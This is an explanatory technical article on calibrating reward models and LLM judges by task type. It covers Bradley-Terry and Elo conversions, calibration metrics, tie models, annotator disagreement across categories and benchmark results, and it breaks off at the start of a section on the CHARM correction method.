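# Calibrating Reward Models Separately for Each Task Type

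## Reward models, judges and what a calibrated score means

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to predict which answer in each pair people prefer. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to score one answer or compare several, without this special training. Both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of tuning a chat model to human preferences. It trains the policy model, which is the model that writes the answers, to get higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers also use judges to rank finished models.

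Prompts fall into task types, or categories, such as code, mathematics, creative writing and factual questions. A scorer's errors may differ between categories, so a correction that works for all prompts pooled together may not work for any single category. One remedy is to correct the scores separately for each task type. How much this can achieve depends on what a score means, and a score means very little on its own.

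### From two scores to a probability

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly names quantum superposition as the idea behind the thought experiment and scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third repeats this error in a longer sentence and scored 4.66.

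The figure 4.48 is neither a mark out of five nor a probability of being correct. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

p(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

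A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In the cat example, the correct answer scores 0.01 higher than its one-word corruption, which implies a 50.2% probability that people prefer the correct answer. It scores 0.18 lower than the longer wrong answer, which implies a probability of 45.5%.

Training fits the scores to human choices through a loss on each pair:

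loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the score of the answer the rater chose and r⁻ the score of the rejected answer. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes raise the loss far more than confident successes lower it, which pulls the score gap towards the raters' actual split of opinion. If three in four raters prefer answer 1, the average loss is lowest when answer 1 leads by 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences and warns that the Bradley-Terry model is only a local approximation to a messier process of human feedback.

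An LLM judge's scores do not come from such a loss. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) told thirteen judges to rate the correctness of an answer with a single number between 0 and 1. They took the first number in the output as the score and recorded 0.5 when the output was unusable. These scores have the same range as probabilities, but whether they are calibrated has to be measured.

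### Elo ratings and the win rates they imply

Human preferences between whole models often come as Elo ratings, a scale that began in chess. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows a user the answers of two anonymous models to the user's own prompt and records which one the user picks. The site converts the votes into one rating per model, and the gap between two ratings implies a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one policy model's answer to the other's:

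win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_B − Elo_A) / 400))

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 64% of comparisons. With a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated model should win 91%. A tie counts as half a win, so a record of 58% wins, 12% ties and 30% losses also scores 64%.

This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) equates one unit of reward score with about 174 Elo points. The 100-point gap is then 0.58 of a unit, and σ(0.58) is again 0.64. The units convert, so a reward model's scores can be compared directly with human ratings. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting reward models with Chatbot Arena ratings, does this by averaging σ(score difference) over all prompts to get the win rate that the reward model implies.

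That mean differs from a count of wins. Suppose policy model A leads B by 3 points on one prompt and trails by 1 point on two others. A's win probabilities are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.27, and their mean is 0.50. A count gives A one win in three, or 0.33.

### Probability calibration

A scorer has probability calibration if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, the predicted outcome occurs in a share p. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) writes this condition for preferences as E[Y | q] = q, where q is the stated probability that people prefer the first answer, and Y is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. For example, people should prefer the first answer in about 80% of the comparisons where q is 0.8. Afrin and Shihab point out that calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the judge. The same judge can be calibrated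 on one mix of prompts and miscalibrated on another.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common measure of miscalibration. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and computes the absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better for both measures.

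Ten cases are enough to show the two measures disagreeing. A judge gives five answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and four of them are. It gives another five answers 0.6, and two of them are correct. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. The Brier score is 0.225. The table compares this judge with a corrected version, which gives 0.8 and 0.4 instead, and with a scorer that gives every answer 0.6. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half.

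| Scorer | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Right at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Corrected judge | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 7 of 10 |
| Constant scorer | 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |

The constant scorer has perfect probability calibration on these cases but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Its Brier score is worse than the original judge's, even though that judge is badly calibrated. Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss (the mean of −log of the probability given to what actually happened). They treat ECE as secondary, partly to keep such a scorer from looking strong. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a judge is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, the two errors can cancel in a single bin that covers both.

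The AUROC is the same in the first and second rows because a strictly increasing map, one that always sends a higher number to a higher number, leaves every ranking unchanged. Afrin and Shihab prove that such a map preserves AUROC in every domain, so a judge can keep its ranking on a new task and still give miscalibrated probabilities there. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can change, however, as it does in the table when the weaker group falls from 0.6 to 0.4. When the task is to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, the pick depends only on the order of their scores, so no strictly increasing map can change it.

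Measuring ECE for preference probabilities takes one extra step because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, enters every pair in both orders with opposite labels before computing ECE. In its calibration test of reward models built on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, ECE stayed below 0.1, and the smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions. Anthropic's 2022 paper compared accuracy with the Bradley-Terry curve at each size of score gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very well, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The difference was small, and the test cases came from the same crowdworkers as the training data, but it is an early sign that mixing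 kinds of prompt can worsen calibration.

Average calibration can also hide errors within groups. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 0.3 chance of rain in two different situations. If it rains on 20% of the days in one and 40% in the other, the forecast is right on average but wrong in each situation. Similarly, a judge might assign 0.7 to a hundred code comparisons, of which 90 go the predicted way, and to a hundred creative writing comparisons, of which 50 do. The pooled ECE is zero, but the error within each category is 0.2. Multicalibration rules out such cases by requiring calibration within every chosen group at once.

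### One word, two meanings

Thies and colleagues observe that the RLHF literature uses "calibration" in more than one sense. Two of these senses matter for corrections by task type. The first, used above, is making stated probabilities match frequencies. The second is removing a bias, as Zhu and colleagues do when they add a constant to the scores of one over-valued policy model until its implied win rate matches the one from human ratings.

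From here on, *probability calibration* means the match between probabilities and frequencies, and a *probability map* is a function fitted to produce that match. A *score offset* is the constant that Zhu and colleagues add. "Win rate" always means how often one policy model beats another, although *RewardUQ* uses the term for a reward model's accuracy.

The two senses of calibration are related. Afrin and Shihab show that the calibration error, computed over exact probabilities without bins, is at least as large as the gap between the mean stated probability and the actual frequency. The original judge in the table has a mean of 0.75 and a frequency of 0.60, and that gap of 0.15 is its entire ECE. An offset that matches the implied win rate to the human one closes this kind of gap. It may leave other errors, since a scorer can be right on average while overstating its strong preferences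 and understating its weak ones.

### What shifts and stretches can change

Suppose a reward model scores every code answer 2 points too high. For choosing between two answers to the same code prompt this does no harm, because the constant cancels:

σ((r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this invariance as the reason why a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning. Such a constant does not change the Bradley-Terry loss either, so training leaves it arbitrary. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every answer that scores above 5 in a mixed data set. The Anthropic researchers faced this problem when they compared reward models on answers above a given score, so they first shifted each model's scores to the same mean. *RewardUQ* describes a related problem in ensembles, where the spread of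 several reward models' scores for the same answer serves as a measure of uncertainty. If each model has its own arbitrary constant, the models seem to disagree when they do not. A penalty that keeps scores centred near zero prevents this.

When a judge states a probability for a single answer, adding a constant to its score changes the result, because there is no second score to cancel the constant as there is in a pairwise comparison. The correction in the ten-case table is a shift of this kind. On the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), moving from 0.9 to 0.8 and moving from 0.6 to 0.4 are both steps of −0.81, so one constant repaired the whole error.

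A stretch multiplies the scores, and so the gap between them, by a positive number. A gap of 0.4 implies a preference of 60%, and three times that gap implies 77%. Because a stretch changes the stated confidence but not the preferred answer, it is the natural way to correct over- or under-confidence. Temperature scaling, a common probability map, works this way by dividing the log-odds by a fitted constant. If each category has its own stretch, the order of answers within a category stays the same, but the order across categories may change. A stretch also shifts implied win rates. With the earlier leads of 3, −1 and −1, halving all scores raises A's implied win rate to 0.52 and doubling them lowers it to 0.41, although the preferred answer in each comparison stays the same. The size of any offset fitted to a win rate therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

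Adding a constant to the scores of only one policy model's answers can reverse a preference. Suppose the longer wrong answer about the cat came from an over-valued policy model and the correct one from another. An offset of −0.20 lowers the wrong answer's score from 4.66 to 4.46, below the correct answer's 4.48, so the correct answer is preferred. But because the offset does not depend on content, it reverses every comparison in which the over-valued model led by less than 0.20, including those in which its answer was better. Only evidence about particular reward models and prompts can show whether the reversals do more good than harm.

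### The two benchmarks

Much of that evidence consists of scores on two public tests. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, has four categories: Chat (129 prompts), Safety (441), Math (529) and Code (228). Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer, nearly all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The wrong answers in Chat contain a planted factual error, while those in Math and Code are failed attempts, identified using reference solutions or unit tests. Every answer exists in three styles (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting), so each prompt yields nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. Random guessing gets 50%. Hard accuracy is measured on comparisons where the wrong answer has the showier style, easy accuracy where the right answer does, and normal accuracy where the styles match.

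*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) succeeds the older RewardBench and has 1,865 prompts in six categories. The categories are Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160, with demands such as avoiding the letter u), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495, on whether an answer stays on the question) and Ties (102). Outside Ties, the scorer must put one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Ties has prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives a scorer credit for keeping those answers' scores close together and above the wrong ones. Malik and colleagues had LLM judges both pick the best of four answers and rate each answer alone, and reported whichever method worked better. Some later work on judges, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), drops Ties, which leaves 1,763 prompts.

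Only RM-Bench has a code category, and neither test has one for creative writing, though Focus includes some writing requests. Both tests measure only how a reward model ranks answers. Adding a constant to every score in a category, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change the model's result, even if the multiplication makes its probabilities badly wrong.

Thies and colleagues used the RewardBench 2 scores to measure how well calibrated reward models are. The extension of Bradley-Terry to four candidates gives answer i the probability e^(rᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(r) over all four. They left out Ties, computed one ECE per reward model, and compared the ranking by ECE with the ranking by accuracy. The two rankings agreed strongly but not perfectly, most closely when accuracy was measured on Focus and Safety and least closely on Math and Precise Instruction Following.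 The researchers suggest that quality is a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, while in the other two a small mistake ruins an answer, so confidence predicts correctness less well. Because each model has a single ECE over all categories, the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated any model is on Math alone.

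## Why preference judgements differ between task types

A scorer may be better calibrated on code than on creative writing because people's preferences are distributed differently in the two categories, because the judge makes different errors, or because the policy models produce different kinds of answer. The right correction depends on which of these is the cause, and a calibration figure doesn't show that.

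### One difference at a time

Suppose a judge compares answers from two policy models, A and B, and every comparison within a category has the same numbers. In each row of the table, only one thing differs between code and writing.

| What differs | People who prefer A's answer (code / writing) | Judge's stated probability (code / writing) | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 80% / 55% | 94% / 60% | Halve every score gap |
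| The judge's errors | 80% / 80% | 80% / 94% | Halve the score gaps in writing only |
| The answers | 50% / 50% | 50% / 60% | Remove a bonus for bullet points |

In the row for people's preferences, the judge's only flaw is that it doubles every score gap, whatever the task. This causes an error of 14 points in code and 5 in writing. A single correction for all prompts fixes both categories, even though the larger error in code makes it look like a code problem. Where the judge's errors differ between tasks, it exaggerates score gaps only on writing, so any single correction would leave at least one category wrong.

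In the last row, the judge adds 0.4 points to any answer with bullet points, which these readers don't care about. Both A and B use bullets on code, so the bonus cancels. Only A uses them on writing, so the judge prefers A there with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. Subtracting 0.4 from A's writing scores would also correct the numbers, but the correction would be wrong if A stopped using bullets.

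In real data, all three usually change together. Separating them requires several human votes on the same pair, to measure how much people disagree, and a record of what the answers looked like.

### What the task does to people's preferences

Code and mathematics prompts often have answers that someone can check, so quality is close to all-or-nothing. Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of coding problems and model B solves 60%, independently of each other. Voters look only at correctness and call a tie if both answers are right or both are wrong. A alone is right on 32% of the problems and B alone on 12%, so 56% of votes are ties and A wins 73% of the rest. On an easier set, where A solves 95% and B 90%, ties rise to 86% and A wins 68% of the rest. But voters nearly all agree on each comparison that isn't a tie, and a tiny change in the text can determine the winner, as with the single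 wrong word in the answer about Schrödinger's cat.

There is no such test for choosing between two competent short stories. One reader may strongly prefer the first and another the second, so the votes split even though neither reader calls a tie. Votes also split when a prompt leaves the task open. For example, one request in a public preference data set reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer describes the qualities of a good database server, while the other acts as the server and prints a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

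In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied how common such splits are and what causes them. They obtained the individual votes behind two data sets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which answer was better, excluding pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. These diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

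| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what people want, and relatively little from mistakes in the answers. The percentages are rough, because the three researchers who did the sorting agreed only moderately with each other on 50 fresh pairs from each data set. The causes are also distinct from task types, since aesthetic taste mostly concerns writing but people can disagree about length on any prompt. The last line of the table reflects which prompts each data set happened to contain.

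The weight of format can also differ by task because annotators are given different instructions for each one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of over 40,000 human comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues told code annotators to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style, on top of the general guidelines. Annotators of multilingual prompts had to penalise answers in the wrong language. A reward model trained on such labels learns a different standard for each subset.

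Arena voters receive no such guidelines, so researchers have to estimate how much presentation affects their votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French site Compar:IA, fits a Bradley-Terry model twice. The plain version predicts each decided vote only from which two policy models were compared. The controlled version adds the differences in presentation between the two answers, and the change in the ratings measures how much presentation contributed to them. Fitting the controlled version separately for code and for writing would test whether format counts for more in one of them.

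### Margin and tie rate

For a given pair of policy models, two numbers describe how people vote in a category. The tie rate is the share of votes that name no winner. The margin is the share of the remaining, decided votes that go to A. The Bradley-Terry model has no ties, so Davidson extended it in 1970. In the form that Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) use in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, the three outcomes have these probabilities:

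p(A wins) = e^u / Z, p(B wins) = e^(−u) / Z, p(tie) = e^η / Z, where Z = e^u + e^(−u) + e^η

The ratio of A's wins to B's is e^(2u) for any η, so the margin is σ(2u), and 2u corresponds to the Bradley-Terry score difference. η controls the tie rate, which is e^η / (2 + e^η) in an even match and falls as one side gets stronger.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Davidson's model with an older one by Rao and Kupper. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on their strengths. The Rao-Kupper model violates this axiom. For describing categories, Davidson's model has the advantage that a change in ties doesn't change the margin.

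The earlier record was 58% wins, 12% ties and 30% losses, but another category can have the same win rate with a quite different pattern of votes.

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Win rate, ties as half | Margin | u | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 58% | 12% | 30% | 64% | 66% | 0.33 | −1.25 |
| Category 2 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 64% | 71% | 0.44 | 0.03 |

A score offset chosen to match win rates would target 64% in both categories. But people are more often indifferent in the second category, and their choices are more one-sided when they do have a preference.

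Little public data breaks down ties by named task type. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses three datasets totalling about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for web search and images, and 30–40% of the votes were draws. For 3,000 of the text votes, GPT-4.1 rated each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If the usual rate is 35%, a 37% increase gives about 48%. The most subjective queries were more likely to produce a clear winner, which the researchers tentatively attribute to creative tasks provoking stronger feedback.

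If readers have strong but opposite tastes in creative writing, that category will have few ties, and each response will win about half of the decided votes. An easy factual category will have many ties, but one response will win most of the few decided votes. The average gap in Bradley-Terry scores would be small in both cases, in the first because readers disagree and in the second because most votes are ties.

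The tie rate depends on the models being compared as well as on the prompts. Tang and colleagues found that the closeness of two models' ratings hardly mattered, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that models from the same family tie more often than their ratings predict. Allowing for this improved predictions 4 to 20 times as much on votes between such models as on votes overall. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports a compatible result. A statistical model with one tie parameter for all chatbots reproduced observed wins reasonably well and ties less well, while a version with more flexible tie parameters matched both closely. A category that often pairs models from the same family could therefore show many ties whatever its prompts are like.

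Preference judgements also depend on the question asked and on who is voting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected 119,890 judgements from 23,404 people, who each talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. People called a tie in 10% of cases when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The overall tie rate also rose with age, from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Tie rates from different sites are therefore hard to compare, even for the same task type.

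There are also two kinds of tie. In a recent window of arena votes, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts 18.7% ordinary ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes. A Davidson model with a single tie parameter η treats two good answers to an easy question the same as two failed attempts at a hard one. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) separates them by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, which makes "both bad" more probable when both real models are weak on a prompt.

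### How far people agree

Agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between task types in HelpSteer3. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code. Only the multilingual subset was lower, at 0.857.

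These values come from heavily filtered data. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The team kept the three votes that agreed best and dropped the pair if those votes were more than two steps apart, because the task might be too subjective. This filtering removes most of the disagreement that a comparison of categories would need to measure. Zhang and colleagues, who kept every annotation, got a kappa of 0.389 on HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered preference labels on the same family of data, although the label formats also differ.

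HelpSteer3 votes in the general, science and code subsets cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while the multilingual votes cluster around zero. The task type may explain this difference, but a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the multilingual prompts came from an older and perhaps easier source than the general and science ones. Wang and colleagues name both as possible explanations. Any correction fitted to these labels would therefore reflect the annotation company's habits as well as the nature of the task.

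Agreement varies more clearly by topic in unfiltered votes on a single kind of task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a pool of 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and three experts labelled each pair independently. Overall kappa was 0.428, and two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If experts chose the first and second report equally often, the highest and lowest kappas correspond to agreement on about 75% and 67% of pairs. This fits the idea that people agree more when content is checkable, but eight points isn't a large gap, and every prompt asked for a research report.

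Agreement between annotators also limits how accurate any scorer can be, and filtering out pairs they disagree on raises that limit artificially. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. It includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. High accuracy on such pairs would be weak evidence of how well a scorer handles writing prompts on which readers disagree.

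### How judges err by category

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to break down reward-model performance by subjectivity. They took 25 pairs from each of six data sets and asked three annotators how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. They then compared the average estimate with the predictions of a small, widely downloaded reward model. The correlation was 0.802 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on the 106 with several.

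A lower correlation on prompts with several good answers is partly to be expected if people's preferences on them cluster near an even split, because there is less variation to predict. But the mean absolute error is also higher on these prompts, at 0.263 compared with 0.163 on the others. The model's unfamiliarity with some of the data explains part of the gap. On the four data sets it had trained on, the correlation was 0.691 for prompts with several good answers and 0.835 for the others. On the two new data sets, the correlations were 0.251 and 0.694, but the 0.694 is based on only ten pairs.

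Later work on writing separates the judge's error from readers' disagreement more clearly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) gathered 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five data sets, four of them labelled by experts. General LLMs of that time, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below or barely above chance (50%), and did especially poorly when comparing a human-written text with an AI-written one. A reward model trained on professional writers' edits reached 74%, so the judgements contained a pattern that a model could learn, and much of the general judges' failure was their own error. That error was also systematic, since earlier studies had found that LLM judges tend to favour machine-written text. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

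An LLM judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a blinded test with 30 pairs of creative texts, in which an LLM judge matched the human verdict on overall quality in 40% of cases, with a kappa of 0.078. The judge agreed with people more often on whether a text followed its instructions. Yet its verdicts on quality were more stable when the order of the two texts was swapped (83.3% unchanged, against 76.7% for instruction following). The sample is tiny and each pair had only one human reviewer, so a good part of the mismatch could be due to that reviewer's taste.

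The right and wrong answers in RewardBench 2 are fixed in advance, so human taste doesn't affect the comparison. Dadkhahi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to vote several times on each pair, with ties allowed. They scored each final verdict by its distance from the correct one, giving 1 for mistaking a win for a tie and 2 for picking the wrong answer. The first two columns of the table use a majority vote. The third uses a Davidson model fitted on a small calibration set. The model computes the margin from the vote counts as s = ½ log((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)), so a vote of 5 to 4 gives 0.09 and a vote of 9 to 0 gives 1.15. It then sets u = βs with a fitted β, and makes η depend in a similar way on the share of tie votes.

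| Category | Majority of 4 votes | Majority of 12 votes | Davidson model, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.414 |
| Focus | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.287 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.285 |
| Math | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.285 |
| Ties | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.081 |

Under majority voting, twelve votes did slightly worse than four in every category. Random errors would average out with more votes, so this suggests that the judge's errors repeat. The fitted model lowered the error in all six categories, but Factuality and Precise Instruction Following still did much worse than the others, so interpreting the votes better fixes only part of the problem in those two categories.

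The judge's tie rate is less stable than any of these category differences. Dadkhahi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good. It called a tie on 12.4% of them with one wording of the instructions and on 37.6% with a slightly different wording. A team that uses one prompt template for code and another for writing could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the tasks.

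On RewardBench 2, a reward model's ECE tracked its accuracy more closely on Focus and Safety than on Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because small mistakes ruin answers in mathematics and instruction following, but they offer this only as "one possible explanation" and did not test it.

Sample size is another possible explanation. Focus and Safety together make up 54% of the 1,763 prompts in the analysis, while Math and Precise Instruction Following make up 19%. If every prompt counts equally in a model's single ECE, that number mostly measures calibration on the large categories. Accuracy is also noisier on the 160 instruction-following prompts, with a standard error of up to 4 points, compared with 2 for Focus. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Factuality is the second-largest category but isn't among the two with the closest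 link. Computing a separate ECE for each category, on samples of equal size, would help decide between the two explanations.

### Training a judge on the whole split

A judge that could tell how divided people are on each prompt would need less correction by category, but ordinary reward models can't do this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap identifies the pairs on which annotators substantially disagreed. The reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing, even when training used every annotator's vote instead of the majority label. Similarly, an LLM judge tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they diverged.

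Part of the remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to output a mean and a variance, so that the overlap between two answers' distributions gives the probability of a strong preference, a slight one or a tie. The model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model (0.664 against 0.663), but its detection of divided pairs rose to 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the full spread of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. These scores are modest, and both models still miss many divided pairs.

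*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trains LLM judges to estimate the share of people who would prefer the second of two answers. One method trains the judge directly on that share, estimated from ten votes per pair. The other uses reinforcement learning with a single vote per pair and a reward of 1 minus the judge's Brier score on that vote. The expected reward is highest when the judge outputs the true share. If 60% of people prefer the second answer, the expected Brier score for an output of p is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest at p = 0.6. At p = 1, it rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

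On held-out pairs, reinforcement learning cut the mean squared distance between the stated and the target share from 0.1255 to 0.0764 for Gemma-2-9B and raised agreement with the majority from 78% to 87%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE slightly more on the same model (0.0827, against 0.0879), though not on Qwen-2.5-7B, so calibration may not always require retraining.

The main weakness is that nearly all the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. The judge therefore learned to match a simulated population, whose disagreements on creative writing may differ greatly from those of real readers. On a separate data set, PandaLM, it agreed with human annotators 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did, but this doesn't show that it has learned how people's votes are distributed.

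### A coding request judged on its explanation

A user might paste in a slow recursive function and ask why it is slow and how to fix it. Both policy models return a working fix, but one explains the repeated calls in two plain sentences and the other gives a page on algorithmic complexity. The prompt is labelled as code, but tests can't distinguish the answers, so people will choose by length and technical level. Beginners and professional programmers may well choose differently.

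A correction for code will mostly reflect prompts where one answer works and the other fails. Suppose people prefer the working answer 95% of the time on those prompts, but split 60 to 40 when both answers work, as with a request to explain code. A correction that moves the judge's scores close to 95% would be right for most code prompts but 35 points too confident on the explanation request. The correction for creative writing would fit that request better than the code correction.

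*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that isolates this situation. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in style, such as formality or technical level, and four prompts, each written to suit a different answer's style. For the mathematics and coding items, Zhou and Li checked correctness by symbolic matching and by running the code, so only style determines which answer is better. The table gives the share of pairs that each of three scorers got right.

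| Scorer | Chat | Writing | Reasoning (mathematics and code) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge, one version | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| The same judge, scoring each answer alone | 49.3% | 33.0% | 41.8% | 51.0% |

Reasoning was the hardest category for trained reward models, while writing was the hardest for prompted judges. Reward models plausibly learn to look for correctness in mathematics and code, which leaves them little basis for choosing when every answer is correct. The very low figures in the last row probably result from tied scores, which count as errors. Since LLMs wrote both the answers and the prompts that define the right style, the benchmark tests whether scorers follow a stated preference, but real users often don't state theirs.

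Even ordinary coding work varies widely. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collects 6,858 votes from Arena's Code Arena, where people compare two working websites after using them for one to ten minutes. The votes fall into seven groups from Arena's leaderboard, including games, data applications and brand sites. A brand site's success depends on its looks, while a data application has to handle the data correctly. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) studies a narrower case, preferences between two solutions to the same Python problem.

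Differences within a category can be larger than those between categories. In the study by Padmakumar and colleagues, the correlation between the reward model and people ranged from 0.25 to 0.97 across the six data sets, but differed by 0.23 between prompts with one correct answer and prompts with several. Each data set supplied only 25 pairs, so the extremes are uncertain, but chance alone probably doesn't explain so wide a spread. A category works best when its prompts are all judged in the same way. Code prompts are judged in at least two ways, which is a reason to split them by whether a test can settle the comparison.

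*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* trains a model to predict how strong every policy model is on a given prompt and how likely ties are, without using fixed categories. The request about the slow function would get its own estimate. But most prompts receive a single vote, so that estimate would depend almost entirely on what the model learned from other prompts, and it could reflect the same confusion between fixing code and explaining it.

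## Correcting a reward model with one offset for all prompts

CHARM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, applies a single score offset to all of one policy model's answers, rather than estimating a separate correction for every prompt. Its category-wise version repeats the same steps within each task type, so any weakness in the basic method carries over.

### An overrated policy model

CHARM targets model preference bias, the tendency of a reward model to score one policy model's answers higher than human votes justify. Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many policy models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public test, and compared each policy model's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating. Scores and ratings mostly rose together, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a fine-tuned version of a small Google model, sometimes outscored models that people rate much higher. Other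 small models trained with preference optimisation showed the same pattern. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, often labelled by an LLM, to make a policy model more likely to write the preferred kind.

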